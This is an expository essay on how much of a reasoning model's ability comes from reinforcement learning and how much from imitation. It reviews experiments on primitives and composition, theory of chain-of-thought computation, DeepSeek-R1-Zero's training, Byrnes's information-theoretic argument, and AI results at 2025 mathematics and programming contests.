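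*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) proposes two measurements before reinforcement learning begins. The first is how often the model produces a complete solution within a realistic number of attempts. The second is how reliably it carries out each basic operation, or primitive, when told which one to use. This score is the success rate on the weakest primitive, because one missing operation can block the whole solution.

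These measures give three regimes:

- **Amplification:** the model has the primitives and sometimes produces complete solutions, so reinforcement can make those solutions more common.
- **Composition-limited:** the model has the primitives but rarely or never combines them into a complete solution.
- **Acquisition-limited:** the model lacks at least one of the primitives and rarely or never produces a complete solution.

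If a model seems to produce complete solutions without having the primitives, Qu recommends checking the measurements. The model may be using another method or a shortcut, or the test of the primitives may be faulty.

To test the scheme, Qu trained three small models on two operations. Operation F moves the first digit of a five-digit string to the end, and operation G adds three to the first digit, going back to zero after nine. Applying F and then G to 41827 gives 18274 and then 48274. Each test problem needed two to four operations and used both F and G. Before reinforcement, Qu gave copies of each model different training. The table shows their percentage accuracy with one attempt, before and after reinforcement:

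| Training before reinforcement | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 300 combined examples | 0.3 → 17.2 | 0.1 → 23.4 | 0.5 → 39.9 |
| F and G separately | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6 | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, then 100 combined examples | 6.4 → 45.2 | 54.8 → 97.9 | 4.6 → 31.1 |
| F and G, then 300 combined examples | 75.1 → 98.8 | 96.0 → 98.9 | 19.2 → 86.8 |

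After learning F and G separately, all three models carried out each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any test problem in 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning did not improve the two Qwen models, which knew both operations but never produced a complete solution that could be rewarded.

Gemma improved because it occasionally succeeded on the training problems. Before reinforcement, it had solved six of the 2,000 at least once in 64 attempts each, which could be as few as six successes in 128,000 attempts. The starting success rate needed for reinforcement to work varies between tasks and models, since 0.5% was too low for Qwen3-1.7B to learn the film quotation reliably.

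The experiment supports the first measure more strongly than the second. Reinforcement improved only models that had produced at least one complete solution beforehand. But models trained on F and then on 300 combined examples improved even though they still got G wrong almost every time when tested on it alone. They could use G as part of a longer solution, so testing G separately had missed the skill. Qu acknowledges that the experiments have not yet shown that testing the primitives improves predictions.

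The scheme still helps to organise the earlier findings. Qu places the results of Yue and colleagues and of Zhao and colleagues in the amplification regime, and those of Yuan and colleagues in the composition-limited regime. Yuan's experiment fits both regimes. The starting model could already solve pairs of functions with enough attempts, so training began with amplification. Only the longer chains were composition-limited, and the model learned to solve them without practising them. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, problems with up to ten operations fit amplification, while the unfamiliar subject resembles the acquisition-limited regime, because the model had not learned enough of the basics in pretraining.

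### From small experiments to frontier training

Researchers can sort these toy problems because they know the parts of each solution. A mathematical proof can often be broken down in several ways, and nobody has a complete list of the skills it requires. Researchers therefore can't easily tell in advance whether a leading model lacks a necessary skill or has the skills but never combines them.

Most of the models in these experiments had between 100 million and 8 billion parameters. A larger model may start with more skills and combine them more often. A longer reinforcement run can also produce successes that Qu's 64 attempts per problem would miss. A success rate of one in a million is too low to help in a small experiment, but a developer making many millions of attempts could find some of these rare successes and reinforce them.

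*Composition-RL* (2026) provides some evidence from larger models and more realistic problems. The researchers joined pairs of mathematics problems so that solving the second required the answer to the first. On chains of three problems, a 30-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs scored 78%, compared with 58% after reinforcement learning on the original problems alone. The gain was similar to that on toy strings, but the researchers did not control what the model had learned in pretraining, so it could already have seen similar combinations.

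None of these experiments tests the highest human-level ceiling, because the string functions, puzzles and arithmetic are all well within human ability. They show that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond the combinations it practised, but in Yuan and colleagues' experiment accuracy fell by half between chains of three functions and chains of four. A difficult new proof may need a much longer chain of steps, and these experiments do not show how quickly accuracy would fall in a much larger model with more training.

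## What long chains of thought add, with and without reinforcement

Reasoning models usually combine training on outcomes with much longer answers. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 24.7% of 366 problems from mathematics contests held in 2024, using an average of 711 tokens, while DeepSeek-R1 solved 61.8% using an average of 8,793. This comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from the training and how much from the extra computation. An imitator can write long answers too, so a gain that comes from length alone doesn't show whether imitation has a ceiling.

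### A fixed amount of work per token

A transformer passes every token through the same stack of layers (64 in Qwen2.5-32B). Within a layer it handles all the tokens at once, but each layer needs the results of the layer below. The number of layers therefore limits how many dependent steps the model can take before it produces the next token, however hard the question is.

Some tasks need more dependent steps as they get longer. Suppose five cards lie in a row and someone reads out a list of swaps:

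| Instruction | Cards afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| Swap positions 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| Swap positions 2 and 5 | B E C D A |
| Swap positions 1 and 3 | C E B D A |
| Swap positions 3 and 5 | C E A D B |

A model that writes down every row can easily work out each one from the row above and one instruction. A model that has to give the last row immediately must combine all the swaps inside its layers. It could do this with fewer layers than swaps by merging neighbouring swaps in pairs, then merging the pairs, and so on, so 1,024 swaps would take ten rounds. But each doubling of the list adds a round, while the number of layers stays the same. No known method works for lists of every length in a fixed number of rounds, and most complexity theorists believe there isn't one.

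In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on a version of this task with arbitrary rearrangements of five items. Models that wrote out steps solved the task even with few layers, while those that didn't mostly scored about 20%, the same as guessing a number from one to five.

Worked steps also give a model more to learn from, which could have explained the improvement. To check this, the researchers trained other models to predict the same intermediate results but didn't let them write the results down and read them back. These models did much worse. In all these experiments, the models were trained only to imitate correct answers or steps, without reinforcement.

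### What written steps make computable

Li and colleagues also proved a general result about Boolean circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates. If a circuit with $T$ gates can solve a problem, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve it in about $T$ written steps. The transformer computes one gate per step. It looks up the values of the gate's inputs in the text so far, works out the result and writes it as the next token, where later steps can use it. For example, "not $x_1$, and $x_2$" takes two steps, one for the NOT and one for the AND. In the proof, the vectors that represent tokens can grow slowly with the length of the input, and each input length can have a different transformer.

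Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how the benefit depends on the number of steps:

- **Logarithmic in the input length** (about 10 steps for 1,000 tokens): the model gains little, and still can't decide in general whether one point in a directed network leads to another.
- **Linear** (about 1,000 steps): the model can follow any process with a fixed number of possible states, including the card swaps.
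- **Polynomial:** the model can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

The positive results here assume an idealised form of attention (the mechanism that lets a model look up earlier tokens) and a small change to how the network rescales its internal values. The claims about what a model can't do rest on standard conjectures. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) note in their survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that nobody has proved that polynomial-time computation is more powerful than the class of circuits thought to limit transformers without written steps. For transformers that store each number with a fixed number of bits, Li and colleagues prove without any conjecture that models with no written steps can't tell whether a long enough string contains an odd number of ones.

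All these theorems describe what a transformer could compute with the right parameters, not whether training will find those parameters. They apply equally to imitation and reinforcement. Yudkowsky's point that a predictor has a fixed amount of computation for each token remains true in pretraining, where the model must predict the next token without first writing out intermediate steps. In use, the model can write them out. Asked for the prime factors of 8633, it could try 2, 3, 5 and so on, and would find the factor 89 on the 24th try. This wouldn't help with Yudkowsky's primes of hundreds of digits, because factoring their product would take far too many steps.

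The written steps also have to contain something useful. Li and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a model wrote a row of dots as long as the reasoning the problem needed and did no better than when it answered directly.

### The same models with and without written steps

Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, measured the effect on three models that were not reasoning models. In one condition, a prompt asked for a direct answer and a limit of 32 or 64 tokens left no room for reasoning. In the other, the models could write up to 2,048 tokens. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in the two conditions on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, and two sets of multiple-choice questions, MMLU (57 academic and professional subjects) and ARC-Challenge (school science):

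| Model | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.1 → 91.1 | 16.8 → 84.3 | 74.1 → 78.7 | 90.5 → 90.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.8 → 73.6 | 4.7 → 63.3 | 68.8 → 71.3 | 82.2 → 85.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 39.9 → 93.8 | 31.9 → 87.3 | 82.0 → 84.4 | 94.5 → 95.2 |

On mathematics, written steps made far more difference than model size. The 7-billion-parameter model with written steps solved more than twice as many GSM8K problems as the 32-billion-parameter model without them. The steps made little difference on questions that mostly test knowledge. In programming, they raised the largest model's score by 23 points but lowered the smallest model's by 29.

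These gains come from using the same parameters in two ways, so further training can't explain them. But the developers had already fine-tuned all three models to follow instructions, which may have taught them to write good steps. Kurtulush also cites an older result that depends on imitation alone. A 6-billion-parameter model scored 20.6% after fine-tuning on GSM8K solutions, but 5.2% after fine-tuning to give only the final answers.

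### Why published text shows so little searching

A model trained to imitate human text will write steps like those people publish, which are a poor record of how people think. A mathematician may try nine approaches that fail and publish only the tenth, so the proof opens with the right idea. One reason *DeepSeek-R1* gives for not starting with supervised fine-tuning is that answers written by people often leave out reflection and checking.

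A model that has learned only from finished proofs would pick an approach and carry on with it. If the first choice is right 10% of the time, it solves 10% of the problems. A model that can recognise a dead end and start again with a fresh choice, up to ten attempts in all, would solve

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%$$

Both models have the same mathematical knowledge, and the second does better only because it searches. Published text also leaves out steps that readers can fill in. When a textbook skips steps with "it follows that", a predictor has to compute them within its layers.

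Some text records the search for a solution, such as forum threads where people try to solve a problem together or the revision history of a program, but little of it follows a long search from beginning to end. The limit comes from what people write down, not from imitation as a method. A model can learn to search by imitating long solutions that include the failed attempts, and sometimes it needs only a few.

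### How DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers grew

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, released in January 2025, improved most on hard problems as it learned to write longer answers. During training, its accuracy on the hardest of the MATH benchmark's five levels rose from about 55% to 90%, while its accuracy on the easier levels quickly reached 90% or more and stayed there.

The developers counted ten words that suggest reflection, including "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found five to seven times as many by the end of training. Longer answers would contain more of these words even if the model reflected at the same rate, so the count overstates the change. The timing of "wait" is more informative. The word was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000.

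In a well-known example that the developers call an "aha moment", the model was solving an equation with nested square roots. It squared both sides twice, reached an awkward fourth-degree equation, wrote "Wait, wait" and started again. In the excerpt DeepSeek published, the new attempt begins with the same squaring. The phrase shows that the model had learned to go back over its work, but not that it had found a better approach.

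*Nature* published the study in September 2025. In *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, Gibney (2025) quotes an outside researcher who considered it fairly clear that "pure reinforcement learning" can produce very high performance. The reinforcement learning was pure only in that no fine-tuning came before it, since the base model had already learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of text.

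### Whether the base model could already correct itself

R1-Zero's developers say they pretrained its base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but acknowledge that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. They also say that the mathematics and code in the data exposed the base model to a lot of written reasoning, which let it produce plausible solutions from which reinforcement could select the good ones. R1-Zero may therefore have learned to check its work partly by imitation, with reinforcement making the behavior more common.

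To rule out copying from earlier reasoning models, DeepSeek repeated the training on Qwen2-Math-7B, released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model. After about 10,000 steps, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025. The version Qwen's developers fine-tuned to follow instructions scored 7.9% and 4.6%. Reinforcement can evidently produce large gains without text from a reasoning model. But the base model had been trained on human mathematics, and a higher score doesn't show whether it had learned to check its work.

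DeepSeek's early experiments with other small models failed. A 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter one did not improve meaningfully on AIME, and their answers became repetitive as they got longer. These failures show that longer answers don't help unless the added text is useful. The developers conclude that this kind of training needs a large model. However, Qwen2-Math-7B is no larger than the models that failed, so what a model learned in pretraining seems to matter as well as its size.

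### How much of the gain comes from length

A model can also spend extra computation on separate attempts at a problem instead of a longer chain. When GPT-4o answers each contest problem 16 times and the most common answer is taken as final, it uses more tokens in total than DeepSeek-R1, but its score barely improves. On AIME 2024, a vote among 64 answers raised its score only from 9.3% to 13.4%, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% with a single answer. Separate attempts can't build on one another as the steps in a chain can. But the two models were also trained differently, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

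Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, come closer to separating the two changes. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of problem, including Sudoku, geometry and rearranging grids of numbers. They trained two versions in the same way, except that one wrote a chain of thought and the other had to answer immediately.

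They also measured how much the chain affected the answer. They cut a chain of $T$ tokens short after $k$ tokens, made the model answer at that point, and compared the probability it gave its eventual answer, $p_k$, with the probability after the full chain, $p_T$. The average difference is

$$\mathrm{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

where JS is a measure of the distance between two probabilities. A value near zero means that the model had in effect settled on its answer before it began to reason. By the end of training, 18 of the 40 tasks had a value below 0.1.

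On tasks where this value was low and the written reasoning was too vague for another model to work out the answer, the version with a chain was about 5 percentage points less accurate on average than the version without one. On the other tasks, the chain added about 18 points. So training on outcomes can improve a model that writes no reasoning, and on some tasks the model improves much more when it can reason in writing. But the researchers grouped the tasks by how the chains turned out, so their results don't predict which new tasks would benefit. The results also don't show how much of the gains in a large model like R1-Zero come from length.

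At step 8,200 of R1-Zero's training, the developers doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and response length jumped. The old limit had probably been cutting off some attempts before they reached an answer. But training continued after the change, so the jump combines the effects of the longer limit and the additional training.

Some of the growth in length is a side effect of training. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which used reinforcement learning to train a base model with a trillion parameters, found that answers kept getting longer even on simple questions the model already got right at the first attempt. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both lengthened a base model's answers to problems it could already solve. It suggests that training on hard problems makes a model more likely to use words such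 as "wait" in all its answers, and that each such word tends to start another stretch of reasoning.

Outcome rewards can also make answers shorter. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), a model trained with ordinary GRPO on questions about sound ended up writing almost no reasoning. Models keep writing long chains of thought under this kind of training only if the chains help or do no harm.

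Even with a long chain of thought, a model often fails to recover from a bad start. *Re²* (2026) describes a test in which models continued from the first 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of a wrong solution. The more of the solution they were given, the further their accuracy fell below what they achieved from a fresh start. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes gets stuck in the same way. It solves 79.8% of AIME 2024 problems in a single attempt, but 90.0% at least once in 64 attempts. LeCun's concern about compounding errors therefore still has some force.

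## How much of a finished model comes from imitation

In *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (July 2026), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that imitation still explains most of what reasoning models can do. He accepts that RLVR matters a great deal to performance and expects companies to use more of it, but he compares its contribution to an elephant and imitation's to Mount Everest.

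Byrnes counts pretraining and SFT as imitation, except when a company fine-tunes a model on the chains of thought of another model trained with RLVR. He counts that as reinforcement learning, because the copied skill came from RLVR.

### One bit per attempt

Byrnes's first argument is about how much information each kind of training can give a model. An RLVR attempt ends in a pass or a fail. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, the result carries on average

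$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. This is at most 1, when half the attempts succeed. It falls to 0.08 at a success rate of 1% and 0.011 at 0.1%. The length of the attempt does not appear in the formula, so a pass after 10,000 tokens carries no more than a pass after ten.

Prediction gives a signal at every token. A token the model gave probability $q$ carries $-\log_2 q$ bits, so if the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.05, that token carries 4.3 bits. In Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, the philosopher Toby Ord roughly estimates the average bits per token by comparing GPT-4's size with its training data. Its roughly $10^{12}$ parameters can hold about $3 \times 10^{13}$ bits, and it trained on about $10^{13}$ tokens, so it has about 3 bits of storage per token.

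At 3 bits per token, 10,000 tokens of text carry 30,000 bits, while a 10,000-token attempt carries at most one. If a developer splits computation equally between imitation and reinforcement learning, and every token takes the same computation, reinforcement learning supplies about 0.003% of the information. Byrnes's own figure for an equal split is 0.01%. R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts supplied at most 5.3 million bits, or 0.7 megabytes, about which answers were right. Its 14.8 trillion tokens of pretraining text supplied about 5.5 terabytes.

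Byrnes also infers that reinforcement makes only about 0.01% of the changes to a model's parameters, unless the learning rates differ drastically. That doesn't follow because, as a commenter on the post pointed out, rewarding a successful attempt raises the probability of every token in it, much as pretraining on the same transcript would. The thousands of tokens in the transcript determine what changes, and the reward only determines whether they are reinforced. But the transcript contains less that is new to the model than a person's solution would, because the model wrote it.

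The one-bit limit is also an average, and it applies only to pass-or-fail rewards. A success with a one-in-a-million chance carries about 20 bits, and a graded reward can carry more than one bit every time.

Byrnes offers a second measure, which he calls bits of selection. In his made-up example, random text solves a task with probability $10^{-100}$, imitation raises this to 0.1%, and reinforcement raises it to 90%:

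$$\log_2\frac{10^{-3}}{10^{-100}} \approx 322 \qquad\qquad \log_2\frac{0.9}{10^{-3}} \approx 10$$

Reinforcement would contribute more on the twenty-step problem from the theory, where going from $10^{-20}$ to 0.36 takes 65 bits. Byrnes argues that in such cases random text would also be far less likely to produce such a long solution, so imitation's share grows too. This is true, but it means imitation gets the larger share on almost any task, because the measure includes the bits needed for spelling and grammar. A human-level ceiling depends on the last few bits, since a model could owe 99.9% of its selection to human text and still use the rest to solve something that no person had solved.

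### What companies buy and what base models can do

Byrnes also points out that companies still buy data for their models to imitate, and he thinks worked reasoning by experts makes up much of it. He cites an estimate that each company spends $10 billion to $15 billion a year on data of all kinds, but this includes environments for reinforcement learning, and he could not separate the two. The purchases show that imitation is still useful, though perhaps only in combination with reinforcement learning, since developers may buy some of the data to prepare a model for it.

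Byrnes then cites three papers in which models without RLVR come close to models with it. Two are Yue and colleagues' comparison over many attempts and Karan and Du's sampling method. The third appears to be *Neural Thickets* (2026), which makes many random changes to a pretrained model's parameters, checks which changed versions do well on a task and combines their answers. He says the results are comparable to those of RLVR. But checking which versions do well is a kind of reward, so the experiment is better evidence that good solvers lie close to the pretrained model than that a predictor needs no feedback on its answers.

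Byrnes warns against relying on these papers because they are old for the field and used open models instead of the leading ones. He also cites *ProRL* as claiming the opposite, though he doesn't think it proved the claim.

### Learning when to use a known move

Byrnes's most specific evidence is *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025). Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues tried to reproduce a reasoning model's performance using its base model and a handful of nudges.

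The researchers first used patterns in a reasoning model's internal activity to sort the sentences in its chains of thought into 5 to 15 types, such as checking a result or backtracking. For each type, they trained a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the base model's internal activity to make it write that kind of sentence. They then ran the two models together as a hybrid. When both models predicted the same next token, the hybrid used it. When they disagreed, the reasoning model's activity determined which type of sentence was needed, and the base model chose the token with the matching vector applied.

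The measure of success is how much of the gap between the two models the hybrid closes. Three of the reasoning models started from Qwen2.5-32B, which allows a fairly direct comparison. These are their scores on MATH500:

| Training after pretraining | Base model | Hybrid | Reasoning model | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement only | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60% |
| SFT on DeepSeek-R1's outputs | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15% |
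| SFT, then reinforcement | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 14% |

Across three mathematics benchmarks and four sizes of model, the hybrid closed 76% of the gap for models trained by reinforcement alone, while steering only 5% to 12% of tokens. The paper's figure for SFT is 11%, but that average includes the mixed model. The four purely distilled models average about 8%. The hybrid did worse than the base model when random vectors replaced the trained ones.

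Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning techniques it already has, while supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's outputs teaches it new ones. Byrnes thinks this is a good default picture. He suggests that a base model's training text shows people persisting, backtracking and switching strategy, but that the model can't easily learn from text which of these will help at a given point in its own reasoning.

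The experiment does not rule out a larger contribution from reinforcement. The reasoning model takes part throughout, and the researchers trained the steering vectors with its next tokens as the target. On MATH500 the hybrid closed 95% of the gap for the smallest model but only 50% and 60% for the two largest, where reinforcement had added the most. The 15 moves do not fully account for those larger gains. The limit of 2,048 tokens per answer also excluded the very long chains that reasoning models write on hard problems. The researchers acknowledge that the steering vectors may have caused the poor result for SFT.

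### Why so few bits go so far

One reader replied to Byrnes that pretraining teaches a model countless facts, such as which pastry Baker Brun is known for, and that almost none of them affect how well it reasons. A complete reinforcement learning program, by contrast, fits in about 500 lines of code. If general methods of reasoning are similarly compact, a stage of training that conveys little information could still change what matters most.

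Another reader asked why companies would spend 20% or more of their computation on a method as inefficient as reinforcement learning. The 20% is a guess, and according to a comment in *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, xAI spent about as much on reinforcement as on pretraining for its model Grok 4. The last dollar a sensible company spends on each stage should bring about the same benefit, since the company would otherwise move money to the stage that brought more. This is compatible with Byrnes's view because pretraining has steeply diminishing returns. Under a commonly used scaling law, ten times the computation removes only about 11% of the remaining avoidable loss. Byrnes adds that imitation would be a more efficient way to make the same small change, and that companies do use it when a stronger model exists to copy, which is not an option for the company with the strongest model.

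In *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, Millidge (2026) offers an explanation, which he labels speculative, for why reinforcement learning often produces strong gains within ten training steps. Judged by the number of bits it supplies, it should be very slow. He suggests that most tokens in a text have little to do with whether a problem gets solved, so most of what a model learns from prediction is noise for that purpose, while the reward depends only on success.

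He points out that SFT on a model's own successes works less well than reinforcement, though it gives a signal at every token. Yuan and colleagues saw this with their string functions. Some algebra helps to explain it. Let $g_i$ be the change in parameters that makes attempt $i$ more likely, and $\bar r$ the average reward in the group. One step of copying the successes, and one step of GRPO without its brakes, move the parameters in proportion to

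$$\sum_i r_i\, g_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{\sigma}\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)\, g_i$$

Apart from the scaling by $\sigma$, the copying update differs from the GRPO update by $\bar r \sum_i g_i$. This term averages to zero over many fresh attempts, but in any one group it pushes the model towards whatever wording those attempts happened to use. If all 16 attempts succeed, copying still trains on every token, while GRPO changes nothing. If 15 succeed, copying discards the single failure, which is the most informative attempt in the group, while GRPO gives it the largest weight, −3.87.

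Millidge also argues that reinforcement learning is limited because it gives a model so little information. It can make a small, precise change to a strong model, but it could not teach a model English from scratch. Developers therefore use mid-training on text that resembles the behaviour they want, so that the model succeeds more often at the start of reinforcement learning and has less left to learn. Millidge thinks reinforcement learning on language models has needed little exploration so far because pretraining already covers so much, and that developers mostly fill the remaining gaps with better data. If he is right, something like a human-level ceiling could return on tasks where people cannot provide good examples.

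### The contrast with AlphaZero

In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, with the rules but no human games. Within days it had gone beyond ideas that players had developed over centuries. Byrnes uses it as an example of what reinforcement learning can do when it builds the knowledge itself. He argues that RLVR has done nothing comparable because imitation first gives the model what people have worked out, and reinforcement learning then adjusts that knowledge a little.

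His test is how much experts have to learn before they can follow the result. A teenager starting number theory needs years of study to understand the Langlands program, a set of conjectures linking distant parts of mathematics. Mathematicians who read an AI system's work on the unit distance conjecture could follow it quickly because it used concepts they already knew.

That is a stricter test than going beyond what people collectively know. A short proof that everyone had missed for decades goes beyond collective knowledge, even if a specialist can read it in an afternoon. Byrnes was also writing before the many mathematical results of that autumn.

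AlphaZero had advantages that RLVR lacks. It searched ahead at every move and trained itself to match the improved choices, so it received far more than one bit of information per game. It also had a perfect simulator and an opponent always at its own level. When a commenter objected that Go is unusual in such ways, Byrnes replied that this made his point about language models stronger. These differences do support his account of how today's models get their abilities, but they also make AlphaZero weak evidence about how far RLVR could go with a better training signal.

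The comparison also limits what we can conclude from Venhoff and colleagues' result. AlphaZero used only legal moves that any beginner knows, and it played better than humans entirely because it chose better when to use each one. Learning only when to use familiar moves can therefore still lead to play far beyond the human level.

### Better predictors since 2026

Imitation has also been getting better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), took a position close to Byrnes's, that other methods mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor. He reported the log-perplexity (average loss per token) of OpenAI's base models on code that OpenAI had kept out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), it was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76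 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. The geometric average of the probability given to the correct token therefore rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%.

Most of the fall is recent. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. The commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suspects that this was a one-off recovery, with OpenAI catching up after it fixed problems that had stalled its pretraining for two years. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. But Anthropic has also published its losses, and *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026)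 describes a sharp drop for an internal model from November.

The same data show how much can change while prediction stays still. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply to Pachocki, notes that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement stage. The reply compares losses with scores on Anthropic's internal index of general capability, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists these figures for OpenAI's models:

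| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The reasoning models o1 and o3 gained 15.5 and 22 points over GPT-4o with almost no improvement in prediction, while GPT-4.5, a clearly better predictor, gained 10 points. The larger gains can't all be credited to reinforcement learning, because reasoning models also use more computation on each answer.

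Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated the split for 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He predicted each model's score on a public capability index from its base model's loss and its release date. At the same base-model loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). The 52% covers everything outside pretraining, including better supervised fine-tuning.

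Ivanov's figure of half and Byrnes's figure of 0.01% can both be right. Ivanov's is a share of recent progress, which covers only the difference between one good model and the next, while Byrnes's is a share of all the information a model has learned since its parameters were random.

Imitation and reinforcement also multiply each other's effects, so any split of the credit between them is partly arbitrary. A drop in loss from 0.91 to 0.76 nats per token makes a typical 1,000-token passage about $10^{65}$ times as probable. If correct solutions to hard problems gain even a small part of that increase, reinforcement can find and reward solutions that the older model would not have produced in any realistic number of attempts.

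## Results against elite contestants and on open problems

Researchers can compare finished systems directly with people, regardless of how much of the systems' ability comes from imitation and how much from reinforcement. Contests allow this comparison on new problems under fixed rules, but whoever sets a problem with an exact answer already has a solution to it. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems also solved several famous problems that nobody had solved before.

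### Contests in 2025

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives school students six problems over two sessions of four and a half hours, with up to seven points for each written proof. In July 2025, a version of Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think solved five of the six perfectly, scoring 35 of 42 points. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that the system worked in ordinary language within the time limit, and that IMO coordinators graded its proofs by the same criteria as students' proofs. A year earlier, DeepMind's systems had scored 28 points, but they took two to three days and needed experts to translate the problems into a formal language.

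OpenAI's entry also scored 35, without tools or internet access. Three former medallists graded each proof and had to agree on the score, according to the company's statement in Willison (2025), *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*. About 8% of contestants win gold, so both systems outscored most of an already elite group. But five students got all 42 points that year, so neither system matched the best contestants.

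OpenAI entered the same model, along with others, in the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. The entry ranked sixth against 330 human contestants, under the same five-hour limit and cap of 50 submissions. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score* (2025) says the company had not trained any of the models for the contest, and that a simple program chose which of their solutions to submit. In 2024, OpenAI had finished in the 49th percentile with a model heavily fine-tuned for the contest and an elaborate hand-built testing strategy.

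At the finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) in September 2025, 139 university teams had five hours to solve 12 problems. Only completely correct programs count, and total time breaks ties. OpenAI's entry solved all 12. The best human team, from St Petersburg State University, solved 11 (ICPC, 2025). Google's entry solved 10 in a combined time of 677 minutes, which would have placed it second among the university teams, ahead of the University of Tokyo, which solved 10 in 1,116 minutes.

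In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, OpenAI said that the ICPC's judging system graded its models' programs alongside the teams'. Willison (2025) confirmed with an OpenAI researcher that the models could run code but had no internet access. GPT-5 solved 11 of the problems. An experimental model solved the hardest one, but the judge accepted its program only on the ninth submission. A programming contest therefore gives a system a reliable way to rule out wrong solutions during the contest, which the IMO does not.

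### A solution that no human team found

No team solved Problem C at the ICPC finals, but Google's system solved it within half an hour. Neither of the top two teams submitted an attempt, so they may have decided their time was better used on other problems. Lin and Cheng (2025), in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*, describe the solution in enough detail to show what made the problem hard.

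A network of ducts carries liquid to a set of reservoirs, and each duct can be open, closed or partly open. The aim is to fill all the reservoirs as soon as possible. If they are the same size, this means making the slowest flow as fast as possible. With $f_i(x)$ for the flow into reservoir $i$ when the ducts have setting $x$, the problem is to find

$$\max_x \min_i f_i(x)$$

There are infinitely many settings to choose from. Gemini's solution gives each reservoir a priority $w_i$, with the priorities adding up to 1. For any fixed priorities, a standard technique called dynamic programming finds the setting with the highest weighted total flow. The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, then allows the two searches to change places:

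$$\max_x \min_i f_i(x) = \min_w \max_x \sum_i w_i f_i(x)$$

The program can therefore search for the priorities that make the best weighted flow as small as possible. Suppose a source can send 4 litres a minute to reservoir A, 2 to reservoir B, or any mixture. Sending a share $t$ to A gives flows of $4t$ and $2(1-t)$, and the smaller flow is largest at $t = 1/3$, when both are 4/3. If A has priority $w$ and B has priority $1-w$, the best weighted flow is the larger of $4w$ and $2(1-w)$, which is smallest at $w = 1/3$, when it is also 4/3.

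The second search is easier because the best weighted flow is a bowl-shaped function of the priorities. The program compares the function's values at two points, discards the part of the range that can't contain the minimum, and repeats. With several priorities, it runs one such search inside another.

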